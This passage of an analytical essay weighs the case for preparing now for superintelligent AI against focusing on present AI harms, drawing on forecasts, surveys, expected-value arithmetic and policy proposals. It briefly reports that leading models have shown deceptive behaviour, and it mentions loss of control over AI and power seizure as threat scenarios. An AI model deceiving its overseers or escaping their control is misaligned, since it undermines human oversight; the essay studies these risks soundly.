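The terms multiply, so halving any of them halves the saving. The conclusion therefore depends most on the term people know least about, the share prevented. The programme passes whether the chance of arrival is 7.5%, which Davidson's formula gives without any expert forecasts, or 50%, which is close to the uncorrected 2023 survey. Nobody has a comparable range for the share prevented. A sceptic can make a stronger case by questioning this share than by questioning the forecasts, because someone who believes that research on unbuilt machines achieves almost nothing could put it at 0.01% or zero, and would reject the programme even if she trusted the experts completely.

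Under this rule, a preparation can also be too expensive. The expected loss is 2% of $10 trillion, or $200 billion, so a worldwide halt to AI development that cost $1 trillion would fail the rule even if it prevented all of the harm. The halt might pass if the loss were human extinction.

The example leaves out discounting. At a rate of 3% a year, a saving made 20 years from now is worth about 55% as much as one made today, which cuts the $2 billion to $1.1 billion. Even a programme worth more than it costs may be a poor choice if the same $1 billion would do more good elsewhere.

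### Lead time

Preparation has to be finished, or at least well advanced, before the machines arrive. Suppose a forecaster thinks the chance that they will have arrived rises evenly from 20% at the end of 2040 to 50% at the end of 2050. She wants an international treaty with trained inspectors, which she expects to take 15 years.

If she aims to have the treaty ready by her median date, she starts at the end of 2035 and has a 50% chance of being too late. If she starts at the end of 2026, the treaty is ready at the end of 2041, and the chance of being too late is 23%. Her median alone doesn't show how much the nine-year delay raises the risk. Even someone with a median of 2070 has no time to spare for a 15-year project if she gives a 10% chance of arrival within 15 years, because the project could be too late even if it started immediately.

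A higher chance of early arrival does not always strengthen the case for a long project. A second forecaster has the same median but gives a 35% chance of arrival by the end of 2040. By her forecast, starting immediately lowers the chance that the treaty comes too late from 50% to 36.5%. This is about half the improvement under the first forecast, because many of the early arrivals would come before anyone could finish the treaty. She has more reason to look for measures that take five years, or that do some good while still incomplete.

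The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) calls for more research on the grounds that making human-level machines safe would take several decades of research and coordination, as managing climate change does. Its two authors wanted this research even though they expected such machines later than AI scientists typically did, and didn't think they were likely to arrive within two decades.

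That estimate is also a judgement, and forecasters have had no more practice making it than predicting arrival dates. If the treaty took only five years, the first forecaster could wait until the end of 2036 to start on it and still have it ready on the same day.

### What to do early and what to leave

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord discussed which work is worth doing long before a danger arrives. (An existential risk threatens human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.) He began with a reason to wait, which he called nearsightedness. Someone who starts early knows less about what to work on than she would later. She might spend ten years on making self-improving AI safe, only to learn that AI was not the main danger, that a different part of the problem mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have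 done the work anyway.

But Ord also gave several reasons to start early. A movement heading in the wrong direction gains more the sooner it changes course. Training is useful for longer if it comes first. An hour spent recruiting others might produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research has to happen in sequence, like building the storeys of a skyscraper, and extra people can't speed it up much. He was least certain about this last reason, because his business examples took a couple of years at most.

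He concluded that money, influence, skills and advocates are worth building up early, because people can later direct them at whatever turns out to matter, and that detailed research on a particular danger is mostly better left until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same work done later, while work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. These are guesses, and he asked for more quantitative work.

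Ord took his dates from the Müller and Bostrom survey, which put advanced AI 25 to 35 years away, and recommended a decade of mostly general preparation before the focus moved to specific risks. That decade ended in 2024, so by his schedule more of the work should now address specific risks, even if we use the 2014 forecasts, which were slower than today's.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason to do some of the preparation sooner. If AI came late, many people would have decades to work on its safety, but if it came early, only those already working on it could help. When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort, so each doubling of effort adds about the same amount. One more year of work then raises that chance about ten times as much for a problem that will receive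 100 years of work as for one that will receive 1,000.

He defined early as within 20 years and late as 20 to 70 years away, and collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median estimates were that early arrival was 0.22 times as likely as late arrival, that present work would be 1.5 times as relevant to early arrival, and that the late problem would eventually receive ten times as much work. Multiplying the three gives 3.3, so by these estimates extra work on early arrival was about three times as valuable as extra work on late arrival, even though early arrival was less likely.

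In a second model, work done now attracts more work later, and the boost compounds until the machines arrive, which favours work on late arrival. The calculation uses the amount of work already done instead of the total effort expected in future. The late problem had already received three times as much work as the early one, so work on early arrival is worth 0.22 × 3, or about two-thirds, as much as work on late arrival.

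Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions, and expected the truth to lie between them. But the inputs are weak. In the first model, using the lowest estimate for every term gives 0.12, and using the highest gives 153. He concluded that the two kinds of work were of broadly similar value, and that people should perhaps give more attention to early arrival than they did. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* later used another model and reached a similar conclusion, that funders should probably spend more now.

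### A message from aliens

Müller and Bostrom concluded from their survey that experts thought superintelligence likely within decades and "quite possibly bad for humanity", and that this was reason enough to research its possible impact before it was too late. They asked only for research, which is cheap, so the forecast did not have to be very reliable to justify it. They also warned that the survey was meant to measure opinion and did not provide well-founded predictions.

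They also offered a more modest argument. They knew of no compelling reason to think that progress in AI would stop or that superintelligent systems would be good for humanity, so they argued that people should investigate the risks. This version doesn't depend on experts, but its weakness is that it also lacks a date or probability. It would have been just as persuasive in 1965, and it doesn't indicate how much to spend.

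The best-known version appeared in The Independent in May 2014. In *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined that a superior alien civilisation had told us it would arrive in a few decades. They thought nobody would simply answer "call us when you get here", yet the world was treating AI more or less this way, with little serious research outside a few non-profit institutes. Russell used the idea again in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As TIME's *Stuart Russell* retells it, the aliens email that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and humanity sends an automatic out-of-office reply.

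The comparison is a good answer to anyone who thinks an event decades away needs no attention yet, but it is less useful as an argument about AI, for several reasons.

The aliens in Russell's analogy know when they will arrive, but nobody has comparable knowledge about superintelligent machines. A better comparison is a faint signal that some astronomers interpret as a message and others as noise. Russell's own view was closer to this. In a review titled *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes him as calling the arrival of superintelligent AI "inherently unpredictable" and giving a timeline of about eighty years, much longer than the wait for his imaginary aliens.

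The aliens also exist already and have their own purposes, while people will design the machines and could decide not to build them. Preparing for AI is therefore more promising, because it can change what arrives. It also means that the people developing AI have to act. TIME observes that Russell himself spent the first half of his career hastening the machines' arrival.

Unlike the aliens, which nobody can study before they land, AI systems improve in steps, and researchers can examine each version before the next. This supports Ord's case for leaving some work until later. An intelligence explosion would remove much of this advantage because the steps would come very close together.

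Finally, the story leaves out whether any response would help. Most readers assume that humanity could do something useful in 30 years, but it isn't obvious what would protect people from a far superior civilisation. The comparison therefore makes it easy to take for granted the least certain term in the decision rule, the share of the loss that preparation would prevent.

### Etzioni's survey and the reply

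Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought that Bostrom had given the public a misleading picture of expert opinion. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* describes how he tested this. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence sent one question to 193 of its fellows, who are distinguished researchers. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose more than 25 years, and 25% chose never.

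Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered superintelligence a threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Etzioni had not asked respondents whether superintelligence was a threat. Müller and Bostrom had asked about harm, and more than half of the most cited authors who answered gave at least a 15% chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad. Russell had taken part in Etzioni's survey and chosen "more than 25 years". Bostrom, too, thought the experts in his own survey gave too little probability to late dates, and said that no part of his argument required a breakthrough to be close.

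Dafoe and Russell were right that the two surveys were compatible. Etzioni's question also did not measure the probability that the decision rule requires. A fellow who saw a 30% chance within 25 years and a 70% chance later would tick "more than 25 years", and so would one who expected to wait three centuries. The first fellow would have a strong reason to support some preparation.

Their other arguments are weaker. They said that Etzioni's reasoning would also excuse people from worrying about climate change. But scientists had measured the warming and understood its cause, and governments knew that burning less fuel would reduce it, so it was much clearer how much of the loss action could prevent. They also cited the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" on 11 September 1933, less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.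 Rutherford's mistake is memorable but, like Wilbur Wright's guess about flight, it is a poor sample of expert forecasts.

Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work, and said that time would settle the remaining differences. Etzioni's best point still holds. If nobody can foresee anything beyond 25 years, it is impossible to tell which research to do now. Ord had made the same point two years earlier to argue for choosing early work carefully.

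### What preparation consists of

By the 2020s, writers had become much more specific about what they wanted people to do. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade. This would bring problems in quick succession, including new weapons, attempts to seize power by the people who control the most advanced AI, and disputes over resources in space.

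Some people think that, of these, only *alignment* (making AI systems pursue what people intend) needs attention now, because an aligned superintelligence can solve the rest. MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They see little point in searching by hand for new drugs if AI will soon do it far faster. But they would start early on problems that arrive before AI can help with them, and on opportunities that will close. For example, the United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. They could therefore agree to share while neither knows who will be ahead, but the winner would have no reason to sign afterwards.

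Their proposals include training civil servants to use AI and changing rules that keep the best models out of government offices. They want developers to build AI tools that check arguments and make forecasts, and governments to keep data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half of machine-learning researchers' work. Chan and colleagues write that Anthropic reported that AI completed 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. The two measures differ, but a government that wants to agree on such a sign probably has little time left.

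Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to pursue three priorities. The first is to find out what is happening. Companies would have to report, in a standard form, how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their systems improve and what goes wrong. Independent examiners could work inside the companies, as government inspectors already do at American nuclear power stations.

The second is to be able to steer and slow the process. Governments could require safety measures before a company expands automated research, or limit how much its systems may improve in a given period. They could also develop ways to pause particular work in a data centre and to check that other countries are keeping an agreement, as well as war games to rehearse a crisis.

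The third is to help society adapt, with emergency plans for mass unemployment or loss of control over AI, better medical defences against engineered diseases, and rules that keep the government's AI systems within the law. Chan and colleagues warn that some of these powers could be abused. A government could use a badly designed law to slow every company except its favourite. Slower progress would also delay medical treatments.

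Most of these measures must be prepared in advance to be useful, but governments would not have to use them until there was evidence of danger. A mistaken forecast would therefore cost them less. Suppose that drafting a power to pause automated research costs $10 million and using it costs $50 billion. If a government uses it only after clear warning signs, which have a 2% chance of appearing, the expected cost is about $1 billion, compared with $50 billion for a pause today. The saving depends on the signs coming early enough, so the three priorities belong together.

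### Tiny chances of vast losses

A common objection is that multiplying probabilities by losses can justify almost anything. Yudkowsky named this problem *Pascal's mugging*. In Bostrom's version, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with many times its value. Pascal doesn't believe him, but however small a chance Pascal gives him, the mugger can raise the promised reward until probability times reward exceeds the value of the wallet. By this reasoning Pascal should hand over the wallet, even though doing so would be a mistake.

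The usual reply is that the chance of harm from AI is not tiny, and 2% is far higher than the mugger's odds. This reply works for any measure that would still be justified if the loss were limited to an ordinary disaster, such as the $10 trillion loss in the example. It doesn't work for someone who must count trillions of possible future people to justify a measure with a one-in-a-billion chance of helping them. Some philosophers argue this way, and the objection is serious for them.

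The argument can still depend on tiny probabilities if preparation prevents only a tiny share of the risk. A single researcher's chance of making the difference between safety and disaster may be one in many millions. People sensibly act on small chances in other cases, such as wearing a seat belt on a short drive, which has far less than a one in a million chance of saving their life. But we know from millions of journeys how often seat belts help, and nobody has such evidence for AI safety research.

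### Wasted work and false alarms

Critics also say that people cannot make a machine safe before they know what it will be, and the history of AI gives them some support. Ord points out in *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay from Forethought, that there were no large language models nine years earlier. Anyone who designed safety methods for the systems of 2014 therefore probably lost much of that work.

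General preparation has lasted better. Ord recalls that when he met Dafoe ten years earlier, Dafoe was trying to found a field called AI governance, a term Ord did not understand. The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments ask for their advice. This growth is consistent with Ord's 2014 paper. It shows that early work can build a profession, but not how much danger the profession has removed. In the paper, Ord also allowed for some detailed research early on, partly to find out whether a risk was credible.

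Preparing also risks wasting effort on a false alarm. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that much preparation would waste little if it turned out to be unnecessary, and that nobody can buy home insurance once there is smoke under the kitchen door. The insurance comparison is only partly fair. Insurers know roughly how many houses burn down each year, and the policy obliges them to pay, whereas preparation for AI is not guaranteed to help.

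People stop listening after too many false alarms, so more than money is at stake. Cotton-Barratt considered a case in which early arrival has a true 1% chance. If it doesn't happen, people looking back will probably think the chance was always close to zero, and that anyone who spent twenty years on it wasted them. He thought this fear of looking foolish kept people from preparing for early arrival. He also thought loud and confident warnings of early arrival could make it harder to get attention for late arrival, which is more likely.

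Ord expects some of this damage in 2027, because so many people misread *AI 2027* as a firm prediction. When forecasters name a year, they may mean it as a median, he writes, but most people treat it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining". He recommends giving a range instead, which is harder to discredit but also gives officials an excuse to pick the date they like best. Ord compares them to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't erupt, because experts consider that credible too.

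### Preparations that speed up the danger

Preparing for superintelligence can also make it arrive sooner. Telling governments that it would give one country decisive power over the others may persuade them to try to build it first. In the earlier example, the programme saves $2 billion by preventing 1% of the harm. If it also raises the chance of arrival within 30 years from 10% to 10.2%, it adds $4 billion to the expected loss and does more harm than good.

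MacAskill and Moorhouse even suggest deliberately starting an intelligence explosion sooner. They argue that if researchers found more of the available software improvements now, fewer would remain when machines took over the research. The explosion would then run for less time before it needed more computers, and its fastest phase would be slower. People would also have more time to use good AI advice before the hardest problems arrived.

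This could be right, but it depends on how many improvements remain and how soon a shortage of computing power would stop the machines, and nobody knows either. If the estimate is wrong, the same explosion would come with less time to prepare. The objection is strong against this proposal and against warnings that amount to advertisements, but weak against incident reports or emergency plans, which do nothing to improve an AI system.

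### When decades become years

The dates in this debate have moved since 2014. According to *Broad Timelines*, "short timelines" used to mean ten to twenty years. That seemed a reason to start work, because preparation could take that long. Many people who now defend long timelines expect human-level AI in ten or twenty years. Chan and colleagues mention tentative extrapolations in which, by the middle of 2028, AI automates research projects that take people months.

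A forecast that the machines will arrive within a few years raises the probability in the decision rule. It also weakens the argument that early work is wasted, because researchers can now study systems that probably resemble the ones they fear. But if safety takes several decades of research and the machines arrive in 2028, nobody can finish in time. The most valuable preparation is then whatever provides more time, so the lead-time argument becomes a reason to slow AI down rather than a reason to do research.

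Slowing AI down costs far more than research, so justifying it requires a much better forecast. At a 10% chance of arrival, the expected loss is $200 billion, and a slowdown that cost $100 billion would have to prevent half of the harm to break even. At a 50% chance, it would have to prevent a tenth. The billion-dollar research programme was worth funding at every plausible chance of arrival, but whether a slowdown is worth its cost depends on the forecast. Forecasts for 2027 support a slowdown most strongly, but they are also the most likely to be too early.

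Ord would prepare for the whole range of his forecast. His median date for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the summary of a 2026 interview, reports that he thinks an intelligence explosion probably will not happen, but is likely enough to justify a moratorium on superintelligence and an agreement between the United States and China that each side can verify. In Wiblin's account of the same interview, Ord accepts that work aimed at early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, but wants to balance it with work aimed at late arrival. He thinks governments do too little about early arrival, and specialists may do too little about late arrival.

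His example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He puts the chance that such AI arrives within that time at one in five, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. For someone who puts the chance at 90%, it keeps only 10%, and that person would probably do more good by helping a government write its emergency plan.

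## The case for putting present problems first

A measure that passes the decision rule can still be the wrong use of money if the same money would do more against problems that AI already causes. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, made this objection in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (New York Times, 2016). Warnings about the singularity had "attracted millions of dollars and spawned a multitude of conferences", she wrote, while developers were building sexism and racism into the algorithms that categorise people and choose which advertisements they see. She thought AI might already be making inequality worse at work, at home and in the courts.

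Critics since Crawford have given several independent reasons for putting present problems first. They argue that these harms are certain, that living victims have the stronger claim, and that we know how to help them. They also argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from these victims and serves the AI companies.

### Known harms and conjectural ones

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell answered it three days later in a statement for the DAIR Institute (2023). They called the dangers described in the letter hypothetical and listed harms it left out: companies exploit workers and take other people's data, synthetic media reproduce prejudice and pollute public information,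 and a few people gain ever more power. Their examples included workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, define the contrast more exactly in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call a risk speculative when its true size may be zero and further research could show whether it is. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then settled whether it was on course to do so. Nuclear war isn't speculative in this sense, because no measurement made today would reveal whether one will start. Narayanan and Kapoor class catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced AI does enormous harm that neither its developer nor its user intended, as a speculative risk like the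 asteroid.

They also deny that anyone can put a well-founded probability on such a catastrophe. Car insurers have records of past accidents and poker players have an exact model of the game, but forecasters of AI disaster have neither, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If they are right, the 2% chance of harm in the earlier example is unfounded.

But astronomers kept measuring the asteroid even though the risk was speculative. Narayanan and Kapoor accept the equivalent for AI, since they want more money for research on its risks, as well as rules that require developers to disclose more. The uncertainty they describe is therefore a reason for some kinds of preparation.

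The philosopher Huw Price goes further in *Big bang, low bar* (2024), arguing that the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering a 2023 *Nature* editorial, "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", which contrasted fearmongering with serious discussion of "actual risks". His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail, but managers overruled them. NASA's management aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while NASA engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100.

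Price suggests using the risk people accept in commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit for an acceptable risk to the whole species. Anyone who wants to set the danger aside must then be confident that the risk is smaller than that, and Price thinks *Nature*'s editors could not have had the expertise to be confident of that.

Price's rule shows when a danger deserves attention, but not how much money to spend on it or which measures it justifies. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. That is a serious objection to requiring a licence to publish an AI model, but it barely applies to a research grant. Studying a danger can therefore require much weaker evidence than restricting people because of it.

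The argument for putting present problems first also requires knowing how large present harms are and what would reduce them, which can be uncertain even when everyone knows the harms exist. Narayanan and Kapoor note that research on the harms of social media is still inconclusive and contested, although billions of people have used social media for years.

*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) made a related argument about urgency, comparing AI with a pandemic still under way, the threat of nuclear war after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and climate change. It argued that if AI leaders believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to anyone who holds that belief. It does not apply to people who think today's systems are fairly safe but expect preparation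 to take fifteen years, because they would need to start long before the danger arrives.

### People who are suffering now

Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter, in the Oxford Internet Institute's *No need to wait for the future* (2023), wrote that a focus on imagined long-term risks "does a disservice to the people and the planet" that AI affects today. They reported that computing now causes more emissions than aviation, and that a medium-sized data centre uses an estimated 360,000 gallons of water a day for cooling. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* makes a similar complaint on behalf of poorer countries, quoting a description of wealthy people's concern with existential risk as "minimizing future suffering while remaining ignorant of actual suffering".

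Part of this argument is about justice. If a company's software wrongly rejects a job applicant, she has a complaint against that company, and the company cannot excuse itself by pointing to a worse disaster that might happen later. This settles what the company owes her and what its regulator should enforce, but a charity or research council that has not wronged her still has to decide where its money would do the most good.

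The case also rests on giving living people priority over people who may never exist. This counts against *longtermism*, the view that improving the long-term future is a central moral priority, when its supporters rely on trillions of future lives. The DAIR Institute's statement calls longtermism a "dangerous ideology". But preparing for machines that may arrive within decades doesn't require concern for the distant future. A child who is ten in 2026 will be 34 in 2050. Most people a disaster in 2050 could kill are already alive, including many whom AI harms today.

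It is harder to answer someone who counts all lives equally and compares AI risk with poverty and disease. Suppose a health charity can save a life for $5,000. It could then save 200,000 lives with the $1 billion that the government in the earlier example wanted to spend on AI research. The disaster in that example had a 2% chance of happening, and the research would prevent 1% of the harm, so on average the research would save one life for every 5,000 people the disaster would kill. It would match the charity only if the disaster would kill a billion people.

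| What the disaster would do | Share the research prevents | Expected result of the research | The charity's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost $10 trillion, with no deaths | 1% | $2 billion saved | 200,000 lives |
| Kill one billion people | 1% | 200,000 lives | 200,000 lives |
| Kill eight billion people | 1% | 1.6 million lives | 200,000 lives |
| Kill eight billion people | 0.01% | 16,000 lives | 200,000 lives |

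In the first row, the programme is worth twice its cost, but a donor who chose it over the charity would be valuing each life the charity could save at less than $10,000. The economic loss alone therefore justifies the programme but doesn't make it the best use of the money. Someone who funds AI research instead of medicine has to believe that the disaster could kill an enormous number of people and that the research would prevent a fair share of those deaths. Both beliefs need much more support than the forecasts provide.

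The same comparison applies equally to work on present AI problems. A $1 billion programme against biased hiring software would also have to do as much good as saving 200,000 lives. Donors may do more good by giving to fight poverty and disease than by funding either side of the dispute about AI.

### Overpopulation on Mars

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Nobody has set foot on Mars, so nobody can usefully work on that problem yet, but some present harms can be reduced without any scientific discovery. In its statement, the DAIR Institute calls for laws requiring companies to document their training data and clearly disclose synthetic media, and companies could do both now.

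Stuart Russell replied in *Human Compatible* that a better comparison than Ng's would be a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Unlike Ng's version, his accounts for the fact that companies are working hard to build the machines in question. Mars would also fill up over generations, so its settlers could respond along the way, while an intelligence explosion might leave very little time.

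Ng's argument was stronger in 2015, when researchers had nothing like today's systems to examine. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have since shown some deceptive behaviour. They regard deception as an engineering problem that developers already look for in safety tests, and they expect better AI to help detect it. If they are right, researchers can now work on at least one important part of the problem, and spending money on it would not be premature.

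Present harms also differ in how easily anyone can reduce them. Narayanan and Kapoor's list includes bias, job losses, rising inequality, the decline of the free press and the erosion of democracy. Governments have failed to solve some of these for generations. In a second essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), they blame the American government's weak capacity for ordinary policymaking. Knowing how to reduce a present harm does not ensure that a government will act. They note that the American government has taken no concrete action even on transparency and auditing, which people on both sides of the argument support.

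### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts people

Crawford called warnings about the singularity a distraction. In its statement, the DAIR Institute likewise called it "dangerous to distract ourselves" with an imagined utopia or apocalypse. It added that talk of powerful digital minds leads people to blame the machines for what their builders do. A regulator who thinks about what "the AI" might want may forget to ask which manager approved its release.

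Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether such talk makes people less concerned about present harms. Their 2025 paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three online experiments from February to June 2024 with 10,800 participants in all. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

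Some participants read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about its present harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

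The table shows how much the headlines about catastrophe changed these ratings. Dashes mark ratings that an experiment did not include.

| Rating | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of present harms (1–10) | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
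| Impact of present harms (1–10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

The headlines therefore made people more worried about catastrophe without consistently making them less worried about anything else. In the third experiment, every group also thought present harms more likely than existential ones. Only the drop of 0.42 fits the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses, and it did not appear in the larger third experiment. But that experiment had no British participants, so it cannot rule out an effect among them.

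*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concluded from the study that the distraction claim is simply untrue. But the experiments tested only a narrow version of it. Participants could raise every rating at once, whereas a legislator who spends an afternoon on superintelligence cannot spend it on hiring software. The headlines about catastrophe also displaced no other news, since the control group read nothing. In a newspaper, they might replace a story about surveillance. The experiments measured people's opinions soon after they read a few headlines, not the effect of years of such coverage on the people who write laws or award grants.

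*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise accepts that the result is evidence against individuals being distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented harms.

There is some evidence of this in how people use the term "AI safety". Mother Jones reports that groups mainly concerned with existential risk have almost monopolised it. A civil servant who asks for advice on AI safety may therefore hear little about wages or discrimination. However, *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* describes a House of Lords committee that heard the warnings and gave priority to nearer dangers such as disinformation and cyberattacks. The committee thought fears of human extinction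 were exaggerated, but would not rule out catastrophe.

Some American politicians now attack both kinds of problem together. According to Common Dreams, Senator Bernie Sanders asked Congress in November 2026 to ban superintelligence, stop the building of data centres and end the greed of the largest technology companies. People can fear superintelligence and still press older complaints about the industry, as Sanders did, though one senator's speech can't show how Congress divides its time.

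People who want society to prepare for the singularity may even have reason to talk more about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public pressure. They tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern rises when the messages describe lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health.

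### Who gains from the warnings

*Nature*'s editorial also claimed that the idea of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because it "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry" (quoted by Price). Companies' commercial interest is a good reason to trust their forecasts less. But the warnings could help firms in this way even if they were true.

The part about investment is plausible, but the part about regulation has become less so. In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a new cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. Fear of catastrophe was one of the main reasons given for the bill. It's hard to see how such a law would help a company that hopes to sell superintelligence.

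The companies may still gain by choosing the remedy. In November, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that the industry had to act differently. Will Fithian, a Berkeley statistician whose reply Common Dreams quotes, agreed with much of this but noted that Wang did not offer to slow Meta down or ask the government to do so. Fithian took both the danger and the companies' self-interest seriously. He wanted companies to stop training new frontier models immediately and elected governments, rather than the industry, to set the agenda.

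Commercial interest can also lead companies to dismiss the danger. Narayanan and Kapoor say that some opponents of a 2024 California AI safety bill were self-interested companies, and others were scholars who thought the government was exceeding its authority. If commercial interest were enough to refute a claim, it would refute the case against the bill as well as the case for it.

### What 272 experts would put first

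In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts to compare 24 risks, from discrimination to misaligned machines. They ran three rounds in late 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then change their answers.

Experts rated the severity of the risks in their own field over the next five years, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to democracy on the scale of a civilisation. They did this once on the assumption that governments and companies carry on as they are, and again on the assumption that they take practical, cost-effective precautions. These five risks had the highest severity without new precautions:

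| Risk | Severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new precautions | Chance with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

The list supports neither camp over the other. Concentration of power and false information were among the harms that Gebru and her colleagues said the open letter ignored, while dangerous capabilities are closer to the risks described in the letter. The differences in severity are tiny, and the ranges around the percentages overlap.

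When all the experts named the three risks that worried them most, the most common answers were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and concentration of power (23.5%). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5%, so even the top answer was only about twice as common as chance, and nearly three-quarters of the experts left it out. Some risks also ranked differently on the two questions. Relying too much on AI was eighth among the experts' main worries but twentieth in severity.

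A financial loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe in this study, one-hundredth of the $10 trillion loss in the earlier example, so a 21.5% chance of catastrophe is far less serious than a 21.5% chance of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues warn that the percentages summarise beliefs, and that experts may have imagined different precautions. The study stops in 2030, so it leaves out any benefit from precautions against machines that arrive later.

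The study does weaken Ng's claim about tractability. Experts thought that practical measures would lower the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by eight percentage points, to 9%, while the chances from inequality and environmental harm would remain above 10%. Saeri and colleagues point out that the largest risks have more room to fall. That can't be the whole explanation, because the risk from competition started lower than the risk from concentration of power and was still expected to fall further. At least in these experts' opinion, the more futuristic dangers are no harder to reduce than the familiar ones.

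### Where the next dollar should go

Saeri and colleagues cite ISO 31000, a risk management standard that advises organisations to divide their efforts in proportion to expected harm. But a very harmful problem may already have plenty of money, while a smaller one may have almost none. A problem's *total priority* is the share of the whole budget it deserves. Its *marginal priority* depends on how much good the next dollar spent on it would do.

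Suppose a government has $100 million. Spending *x* million on present problems produces 30 × √*x* units of benefit, and spending it on preparation produces 10 × √*x*. Any sum therefore does three times as much good when spent on present problems. The square root represents diminishing returns, since four times the money brings only twice the benefit.

| Present problems | Preparation | Total benefit | Gain from $1 million more on present problems | Gain from $1 million more on preparation |
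|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 300.0 | 1.5 | 10.0 |
| $99 million | $1 million | 308.5 | 1.5 | 4.1 |
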